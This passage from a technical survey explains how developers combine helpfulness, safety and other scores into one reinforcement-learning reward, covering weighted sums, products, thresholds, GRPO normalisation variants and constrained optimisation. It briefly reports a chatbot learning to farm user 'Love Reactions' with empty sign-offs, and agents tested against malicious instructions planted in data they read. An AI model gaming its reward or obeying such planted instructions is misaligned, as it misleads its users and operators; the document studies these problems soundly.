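The final reward weights precision more heavily and still gives some credit to a well-supported answer that covers none of the operator's claims. It also replaces the general compliance score with ten specific checks based on reviewers' complaints, plus a penalty for not addressing the customer's request. With the precision-heavy formula already in place, replacing the compliance score this way raised intent match from 60.5% to 70.5% and cut flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. The researchers did not test the checks and the penalty separately.

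A smaller share of the final agent's answers were flagged than of the imitating agent's, but it matched customers' intent 8.9 points less often. Because it also answered in text far more often, flagged answers made up about 7.6% of all its outcomes, against 8.2% for the imitating agent. The difference in quality was clearer in a randomised trial with real customers, where human assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitating agent's. They found critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's conversations and 3.1% of the imitating agent's.

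The final agent had lower intent match than the imitating one, but it closed more conversations without an operator (84.4% compared with 82.2%). A third agent, which Stoianov and colleagues rewarded for following the operators' style, had slightly better intent match than the final agent in the offline test, but closed only 78.6% of conversations without an operator.

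## Rules for combining several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so a developer with several scores needs a formula, called a combination rule, to turn them into one. For example, NVIDIA added three attribute scores with fixed weights, and the compliance gate for the customer support agent multiplied one score by another. Whether the rule adds or multiplies scores can change which answers the policy learns to write.

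Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the policy writes four answers. Answer A gives complete instructions that would work on most cars, and B gives the same instructions with a few details missing. C explains in general terms how locksmiths open cars and what proof of ownership they ask for. D declines and suggests calling a locksmith. The first two rows below give invented scores from two reward models, and the other rows show the rewards that different rules produce from those scores.

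| | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | A |
| Safety score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 | D |
| Sum, counting helpfulness twice | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.48 | A |
| Llama 2's switch, untagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | B |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 | C |
| Llama 2's switch, tagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 | D |

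None of the four answers beats another on both scores, and each wins under one of the rules. Two developers with identical reward models could therefore train very different chatbots by combining the scores differently.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety.

In a weighted sum, the weights set a fixed rate at which a gain in one score offsets a loss in another. If helpfulness has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.2 in safety, whether safety falls from 0.98 to 0.78 or from 0.20 to zero. Many people would consider the second loss worse, but both lower the reward by the same amount.

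The winner depends on the weights. C wins if the two scores count equally, and D wins if safety counts twice. B never wins, because any weights that put B ahead of C also put A ahead of B. A developer who thinks B is the best compromise can't get it from a weighted sum.

Sparrow's training reward was a sum of this kind. Glaese and colleagues used

total = P + (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n − aT − bM,

where P is the preference score and R₁ to Rₙ are the rule scores. T is the number of tokens in the reply, and M is 1 if the reply has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. The constant a is small, so length costs little, but b is so large that a malformed reply almost always loses.

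Preference scores and rule probabilities have different ranges, so the researchers first normalised them by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Under this formula, a reply can make up for scoring one standard deviation worse on every rule by scoring one standard deviation better on preference. The trade-off therefore depends on how much the scores vary, which has little to do with how serious a violation is.

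Meta tested different weights for one reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its chatbot can mark a response with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples to predict these reactions and used its output as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. They kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the new reward.

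Each of the three rewards had its own prompts, so no response was scored by more than one of them. A reply to an adversarial prompt received only a safety reward, and a reply to an ordinary user's message might receive only a Love reward. Any conflict between the rewards therefore arose when training on one set of prompts changed the policy's behaviour on the others. The weights determined how much each kind of training counted.

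In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%. If users of the unmodified version reacted at the usual rate, the larger gain is about one extra Love Reaction for every 3,600 messages. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the paper's results, contrary to the claim in its introduction that these gains came while "maintaining helpfulness and safety". Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both.

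Although the old weights stayed at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, adding a new reward with a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70% to 54% of the total weight and safety from 30% to 23%. The new reward also worked against safety, because users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones. The researchers tried filtering such examples from the classifier's data, but this hardly helped, and they then relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

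The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. With too much weight on the new reward, the policy also learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without helping the user. The researchers considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, but a company that cared more about hearts could use the same data to justify 0.3.

### Llama 2's switch

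Meta used a different rule for Llama 2, which picks one score and ignores the other. If H is the helpfulness score and S is the safety score, both between 0 and 1, then

R = S if the prompt is tagged as risky or S is below 0.15,

R = H otherwise.

Touvron and colleagues then apply the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)), which undoes the sigmoid that had mapped the score into that range. Finally, they whiten the result by shifting and rescaling the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Neither step changes the order of the four answers, but they found whitening important for stable training and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

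On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so D beats C even though C is more than twice as helpful and fairly safe. On an untagged prompt, safety doesn't affect the reward once its score reaches 0.15, so B beats C despite being much less safe. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would rule out B and make C the winner, so the threshold helps set the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, as weights do in a sum.

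The tag is the first check for danger, and the threshold is a second check for prompts that the tag missed. At a threshold of 0.15, the safety model missed 45 of every 100 unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set. On an untagged prompt, each missed response earns a reward for helpfulness alone. If B is unsafe, as its low score suggests, the threshold missed it, and training makes answers like it more likely.

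When the filter wrongly flags a safe response, it trains the policy to avoid a harmless topic. For example, a good answer with a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a mistaken safety score of 0.12 earns a reward of only 0.12. On untagged prompts, the filter's precision is likely to be below the 0.89 that Meta measured, because unsafe responses are probably rarer there than in the safety test set.

The switch also treats scores from two models as if they had the same meaning. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe but useless reply to the same prompt, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, gets 0.05. Training would then push the policy toward the unsafe answer, even though the safety model had flagged it.

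### Multiplying the scores

With a product, a very low score on either target pulls down the reward, however high the other score is. Equal proportional changes in either score have the same effect, so halving safety cancels out doubling helpfulness. C gets the highest reward in the example because it is the only answer with a reasonable score on both.

To choose among Sparrow's eight candidate replies at deployment, Glaese and colleagues used

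total = σ(P − P̄) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n).

P̄ is the average preference score, so the first factor is above one half for a reply that scores above average. The second factor is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule.

The geometric mean keeps the total from shrinking as the number of rules grows, but it weakens the effect of each rule. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of complying with one of 23 rules and is certain to comply with the other 22. A plain product would cut its score by 99%, but the geometric mean cuts it by only 18%. If the safety score in the car example were one rule among 23, and every answer complied with the rest, A would win. Seriously harmful replies often break several rules, which increases the penalty, but a reply that clearly breaks one rule can still rank first if people like it enough.

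OpenAI used a plain product for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the reward as

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score also gives credit for a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative.

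The formula is less strict than the researchers' stated goal of making responses as helpful as possible within strict safety constraints. A borderline response with a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.54, more than a fully compliant response with a helpfulness score of 0.5. Only a safety score of 0 rules out a response completely. Other methods enforce a hard limit on harm instead.

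How developers define the scores matters as much as the multiplication. D gets 0.25 for helpfulness because it doesn't answer the question. If the helpfulness model gave it 0.50 for sending the user to a locksmith, D would earn 0.49 and beat C. OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Its policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was asking for instructions, and now depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A response to a question about car thieves' most effective methods can now give a broad overview of well-known ones.

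To test the approach, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other with safe-completions. It also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse. A reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 4 for the responses it judged safe.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety was about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small drop on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

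The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the grading scale. A bare refusal gets 1 for helpfulness, a refusal with safety information gets 2, and one with concrete alternatives can get 3. The safe-completion reward trains the policy to add this kind of material, which can raise the score even if someone with harmful intent doesn't find it helpful.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also preferred safe-completions. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

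| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe responses that remained were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

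These results are good evidence for the whole method but little evidence for multiplying the two scores in particular. The two models in the controlled comparison differed in their example answers as well as their rewards, and the safe-completion model had learned a third type of response, a partial answer without operational details. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have worked about as well.

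### Requiring every target at once

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) derives a combination rule from the goal that a response should be good on every target. The paper calls a response good on a target if people would prefer it to a reference response, such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they prefer it is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's reward and r_ref is the reference's.

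They want the trained policy to keep the starting model's habits but favour responses that are likely to be good:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × P(good)^(1/β).

Training with a reward u and a KL penalty of strength β leads, if it fully succeeds, to

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(u/β).

The two agree if u is the logarithm of P(good). With several targets, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, provided that the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

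u = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ_ref).

Wang and colleagues describe summing the transformed rewards as a logical AND. This differs from adding raw rewards when, for example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two targets and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same total because the logit scale stretches the difference between 90% and 99%. But their chances of being good on both targets are 81% and about 45%, so the transformed sum clearly favours the balanced response.

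The car example shows the same stretching. Converting the scores to the logit scale and adding them with equal weights gives D 2.79, A 1.69, C 1.25 and B 0.81. C is third, although it came first when the scores between 0 and 1 had equal weights.

The transform also reduces the incentive to improve responses that are already good. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With β = 1, the raw reward increases the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of ten, while the transformed reward increases it by a factor of only 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such responses, so optimizing for the difference mostly encourages reward hacking.

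The independence assumption can fail. Suppose half of readers see working instructions in an ambiguous response and the other half see a vague outline. The first group would call it helpful but harmful, and the second would call it harmless but unhelpful. The probabilities that it is helpful and that it is harmless are each 50%, so the formula gives a 25% chance that it is both, even though no reader would call it both.

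The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the two rewards. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often a response beat the starting model's median on both targets. The transformed sum did better than the baseline both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 191 samples. It did better even when training had barely changed the policy and there was little reward hacking to prevent, which suggests that the logical AND itself helped.

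The test somewhat favours the method, because it counts a response as a success only if it is good on both targets, which is what the transformed sum is designed to encourage. The judge was also trained on the same preference dataset as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

The formula has no weights, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the references have much the same effect. With a higher reference, the policy has to do better on that target before further gains stop mattering. Their best baseline in reinforcement learning gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so they set its reference higher, at roughly the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses.

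For the car example, the formula can use references on the same scale as the scores:

| Helpfulness reference | Safety reference | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | D |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | B |

When both references are 0.5, the rule ranks the answers in the same order as the product. Other reference values can make any of the four answers rank first, including B, which no weighted sum can select.

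### Penalising low scores more heavily

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from an idea in economics. A loaf of bread is worth a lot to someone who is starving and very little to someone with a full pantry. They argue that rewards should work the same way, so that fixing a dangerously low score counts for more than improving one that is already satisfactory. Their transform of a reward r is

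f(r) = b(r − t) if r is at or below t,

f(r) = ((r − t + 1)^(1−c) − 1) / (1 − c) if r is above t.

Here t is the threshold for a satisfactory score, b sets the penalty below it, and c controls how quickly gains above it lose value. When c is 1, the second line becomes log(r − t + 1).

The researchers transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. Their best settings were t = 0, b = 2 and c = 1. With these settings and the logit scale, C has the highest reward in the car example, at 1.02, and D drops to 0.49 because its very high safety score now adds little extra reward.

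They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model this way and compared it with one trained on the plain sum, using a language model as judge. They also removed the extra penalty and the curve one at a time. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Settings | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, c = 1 | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
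| b = 1, c = 1 (no extra penalty) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| b = 2, c = 0 (no curve) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The first row shows a gain in harmlessness with no loss of helpfulness, although the new model won only about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%, and the rest were ties. The result in the last row is nearly as good and requires only doubling the penalty for scores below zero.

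The middle row is harder to explain, because removing the extra penalty should have made harmlessness matter less, yet the policy began to dodge questions and became far less helpful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the settings, and their other experiments support this. In one series, which transformed the helpfulness reward instead, raising b from 2 to 3 increased the helpfulness win rate from 13% to 58% and reduced the harmlessness win rate from 79% to 52%.

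The researchers chose the reward's parameters by averaging the two win rates on validation data, which gives the targets equal weight. This reintroduced the weights they had removed from the reward itself. On the test results above, giving helpfulness double weight would favour the last row.

### Whether a better rule removes the tradeoff

Safe-completions and the utility-inspired transform each improved one target without an overall loss on the other. These results support the view that much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from crude rules. A policy that has learned only to comply or refuse cannot write an answer like C, but a reward that gives credit for both targets can train it to do so.

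Suppose that, after more training, the policy produces a fifth answer to the locked-car question that scores 0.80 on both targets. The answer might explain how to reach a locksmith quickly and what to do if a child is trapped inside. It scores highest under both the product and the sum that counts helpfulness twice, so developers who disagreed about A and C can agree on it. B or D still scores highest under Llama 2's switch, which never rewards an answer for doing well on both targets. The choice of rule therefore affects whether training pushes the policy toward such answers.

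For some requests there may be no fifth answer. If the only useful part of a response is also the dangerous part, any rule must sacrifice some of one target for the other. Multiplying the scores involves the same choice, even without visible weights, because it gives both scores an exponent of 1. Cubing the safety score would make D win, and raising the helpfulness score to the fourth power would make B win. The choice can also be built into a threshold, a reference response or the definition of a borderline violation, where an outsider is less likely to notice it than in a pair of weights.

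A gating network like ArmoRM's sets the weights for each prompt. It learns them from people's comparisons, so they reflect the balance those people preferred. Glaese and colleagues suggest that, in the long term, people should be able to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness when they use the system. This would require training the policy on a range of balances, and someone would still have to decide how much users may adjust.

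## How scale and correlation decide which reward wins in training

Helpfulness and safety rewards with equal weights often influence the policy unequally, because reinforcement learning responds to differences in score between answers. A reward that varies widely from one answer to the next can outweigh one that barely changes, even if the second has a larger weight. A reward's effective weight therefore depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its assigned weight.

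### What GRPO does with a sum

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a total reward r. GRPO turns these totals into advantages:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

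Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that this discards information when r is a sum of several rewards. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and each of two rewards is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| Total rewards | GRPO's advantages | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

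GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage in both rows, even though it met one target in the first and both in the second, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap in reward. The researchers' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so each target contributes its own 0.71. It then rescales the sums across the batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

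GRPO still ranks the better answer higher in both rows, and in a larger group it would rank an answer that met both targets above one that met only one. It mainly loses information about how much one prompt should count relative to another. GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that each total 1, two by passing the first check and one by passing the second, and claim that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would actually be zero, because the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and exactly the opposite on the second.

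The researchers first compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward for the right format and another for the right call. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would also distinguish the two rows of the table, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

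In a second experiment, they rewarded models for solving maths problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
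| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both targets here, although GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier benchmarks. With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model worse at AIME than before training. Length was the easier target, and the policy learned to write shorter answers but got fewer of them right.

Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding length only when the answer was correct worked better (last two rows), and lowering the weight then had a more predictable effect.

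### Rewards with a wider range

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, work out the effective weights in GRPO. Any reward equals its mean plus its standard deviation σ times a standardised score z, so the sum of two rewards is

r₁ + r₂ = constant + σ₁z₁ + σ₂z₂.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any constant offset, so each reward's influence on the sum depends on its standard deviation within the group. If the helpfulness scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the safety scores 0.05, a sum with equal coefficients weights helpfulness six times as heavily as safety.

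Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, saw this happen when they trained models without answer keys. One reward measured the share of sampled answers that agreed, from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's confidence in each word and could take much larger values. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. They therefore normalised each reward before adding them, as GDPO does. *MO-GRPO* (2025) addresses the same problem by weighting rewards according to their variances. Sparrow's running normalisation of its preference and rule scores had a similar purpose.

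Normalising changes the weights a developer has set, though. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each reward's stated weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. If the answers to a harmless question differ by only 0.02 in safety, normalising makes that difference count as much as a large difference in helpfulness. A developer who meant one point of safety to be worth one point of helpfulness should add the raw scores, if the two scales are comparable.

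### Rewards the policy has nearly mastered

Once almost every answer earns nearly full marks on one reward, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four answers to show how this noise can distort the results of both algorithms. In its GRPO example, only the first answer makes progress on a new target, which puts it 0.03 above the group's average on that reward. Noise puts it 0.03 below average on the nearly mastered reward, so its advantage is 0. The second answer makes no progress, but noise lifts it above average on the nearly mastered reward, and it gets an advantage of 1.63.

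Normalising each reward separately doesn't prevent this. In another of their examples, the progress is large enough for GRPO to rank the answers correctly, but GDPO magnifies the noise:

| | Nearly mastered reward, normalised | New reward, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (real progress) | −1.41 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Second answer (lucky noise) | 1.41 | −0.58 | 0.84 |

Stage-aware weighting (SAW) sets each reward's weight at every training step in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A reward whose scores are all close to 0.97 therefore gets little weight. In tool-calling tests on two small Qwen models, adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

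The coefficient of variation suits rewards with a fixed zero, such as a format check. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero, so adding 9 to scores that average 1 would change no preference but would cut the coefficient to a tenth of its value. For these scores, He and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch from each one, but a single unusually bad answer can then change the weights.

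Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average score instead of its spread. Their saturation-aware method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward as GDPO does and then multiplies its weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is 0 if the batch average is at the bottom of the reward's range and 1 if it is at the top. A larger γ moves more weight to the targets with room for improvement.

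The researchers compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards for correct and short answers. Accuracy is the average over four maths benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO, but its answers were much longer. This partly reflects a different tradeoff between accuracy and length, since SA-MRPO by design reduces the weight of length once most answers are short. Longer answers don't fully explain the higher accuracy, because GRPO's answers were about as long and far less accurate. In separate code-generation tests, SA-MRPO's programs passed more test cases than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, but on two of those three they also crashed or failed to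 compile more often.

### Rewards that overlap

Adding two correlated rewards counts what they share twice. Suppose a developer normalises scores for helpfulness, correctness and safety, then adds them with equal weights. If helpfulness and correctness are as strongly correlated as those ratings were in HelpSteer2 (0.94), and safety is unrelated to both, safety has a third of the stated weight but accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the total. Correlation here refers to how scores vary together across answers, not to whether two checks miss the same violations.

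Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the number by which GRPO divides. For two rewards with correlation ρ, it is the square root of

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Correlated rewards make this number larger, so GRPO takes smaller steps. But a reward with a wide range can outweigh this adjustment. CorrGRPO replaces the expression with 2 + 2ρ, which does not depend on the rewards' ranges.

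CorrGRPO changes only the divisor and leaves the sum of the rewards alone, so it multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward's part of the update keeps its direction for each prompt. The method changes how much each prompt counts, but it doesn't stop the double counting, because overlapping or wide-ranging rewards keep the same relative influence within a prompt.

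Whitening, a transformation that makes correlated scores uncorrelated, does change that influence. Bai and colleagues combine it with a normalisation that limits the effect of outliers, and call the method RDPO. They used it to train LongCat-Flash, a large language model from Meituan, on maths, code, writing and instruction following. On the ArenaHard benchmark, the model scored 76.1% on difficult prompts with RDPO and 65.8% with GRPO, and 89.0% on creative prompts with RDPO and 82.5% with GRPO. Results in maths and coding were mixed. On a smaller model, however, RDPO's creative score was 21.5, below GRPO's 26.1 and the original model's 30.1.

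Whitening can also turn a reward against its own target. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, whitening gives the second a negative effective weight whenever

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.5, the limit is 0.80. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 overlap by more than that, so the policy would gain reward for lowering the score with the smaller weight.

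The researchers observed such a reversal in maths training, with weights of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the requested format. The format reward counted only when the answer was correct, so the two rewards were almost identical. After whitening, the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

Even without a reversal this extreme, whitening had limited benefits in Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments. With three rewards, their method raised the weighted training reward by 3.8% over GDPO, but accuracy on new prompts was 43.8%, compared with 44.6% for GDPO, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened.

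### From format checks to safety

Most of these fixes have little evidence supporting their use for helpfulness and safety. GDPO and SA-MRPO were tested with rewards for correctness, format, length and working code. SAW was tested on tool calling and summarisation, and MO-GRPO on simple decision problems, translation and instruction following. RDPO's training included a reward model for general response quality, but no separate safety reward.

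CorrGRPO's test on AI agents comes closest. An agent had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions planted in the data it read. It earned 1 for completing the task and 1 if the attack failed. The two rewards can conflict much as helpfulness and safety do. The table shows results for 390 attacked tasks in AgentDojo, the environment in which the agents were trained:

| Model | Tasks completed, GRPO | Tasks completed, CorrGRPO | Successful attacks, GRPO | Successful attacks, CorrGRPO |
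|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 66.9% | 84.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 80.0% | 83.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 77.2% | 75.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The two smaller agents completed more tasks but fell for slightly more attacks, while the largest completed fewer tasks and fell for fewer attacks. On InjecAgent, a benchmark they hadn't trained on, CorrGRPO lowered the rate of successful attacks for all three. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 13.5% to 6.2%. The results are encouraging, but Hu and colleagues included GDPO only in their coding experiments, so normalising each reward, as GDPO does, might have worked as well here. Programs also checked both outcomes, which avoids the errors and arbitrary scales of learned reward models.

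Saturation-aware weighting is riskier for safety than for format. Suppose 99% of answers pass a safety check and the average helpfulness score is 0.40 out of 1. With γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO would multiply the safety weight by 0.03 and the helpfulness weight by 0.68, so helpfulness would count about 22 times as heavily as safety after normalisation. The remaining 1% of failures would hardly matter for a format check, but for a safety check they could include the most dangerous answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require the policy to keep meeting a target it has already met.

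## Safety as a constraint instead of a reward

Saturation-aware weighting lowers the weight on safety once most answers pass the safety check. A developer who wants the policy to keep passing the check can remove safety from the reward sum and set a limit on harm instead. Training then maximizes helpfulness within that limit.

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) studies systems in which one controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller optimises one and keeps the others within limits. Achiam, Held and colleagues brought this idea to neural networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They argue that specifying a reward and separate constraints can be easier than designing one reward that produces all the desired behaviour, for example when a robot works around people. Their algorithm came with mathematical guarantees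 about the policy's behaviour throughout training, and they tested it on simulated walking robots.

### Adding a limit to a decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting step by step. At each step, the system is in some state and the policy picks an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the step earns a reward r. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The goal is to find the policy π that maximises the expected total reward,

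J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step. If J_c(π) is the expected total cost, the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. There can be several costs with a limit for each, so a developer could in principle set one limit for privacy violations and another for dangerous advice.

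### How a limit sets a weight

Suppose a policy makes a single choice between two actions. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0. The limit d is 0.2. If the policy takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is

p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p,

and its expected cost is p. More risk always brings more reward, so the best policy goes right up to the limit. It takes the risky action 20% of the time and earns 0.52 on average.

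With billions of weights to train, developers can't solve the problem by inspection like this. They usually turn the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The combined objective, the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The policy tries to make L as large as possible, while λ, which can't be negative, moves to make it as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L, so the penalty grows until breaking the limit no longer pays. If the policy is well under the limit, the bracket is negative and λ falls towards zero. A simple training rule does this in small steps of size α:

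λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)).

In the example, the Lagrangian is

L = 0.4 + 0.2λ + (0.6 − λ)p.

When λ is below 0.6, the best policy is to always take the risky action, and when λ is above 0.6, it is to never take it. At exactly 0.6, both actions are equally good, so taking the risky action 20% of the time is also optimal. This makes 0.6 the multiplier for the best policy within the limit. It is also the rate at which expected reward increases as the limit d is loosened, so raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.06.

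Suppose λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1. At first the policy always takes the risky action, which exceeds the limit by 0.8, so λ rises by 0.08 per update and reaches 0.64 after eight updates. The policy then switches to the safe action, which is 0.2 under the limit, and λ falls by 0.02 per update until the risky action scores higher again. From then on, the policy takes the risky action in about one update out of five. Over time it averages out to the limit, but at any given moment it is either too risky or too cautious.

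The developer decided that taking the risky action 20% of the time was acceptable, and that limit implied the weight of 0.6. Choosing a limit therefore fixes the tradeoff just as choosing a weight would. The advantage of a limit is that it allows the same rate of risky actions when the rewards change. If the safe action improved and earned 0.7, the multiplier would settle at 0.3 and the policy would still take the risky action 20% of the time. With the weight fixed at 0.6, the policy would never take it.

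However, a limit is only as meaningful as the quantity it applies to. "At most 20% risky actions" is easy to understand, but a limit of 0.2 on a learned model's output may not be, because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero.

### Safe RLHF's cost model

Dai and colleagues solved the problem of the missing zero when they applied constrained optimisation to chatbots in Safe RLHF. They used their crowdworkers' helpfulness rankings to train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model, whose score C is higher for more harmful responses. Its loss for a pair of responses is

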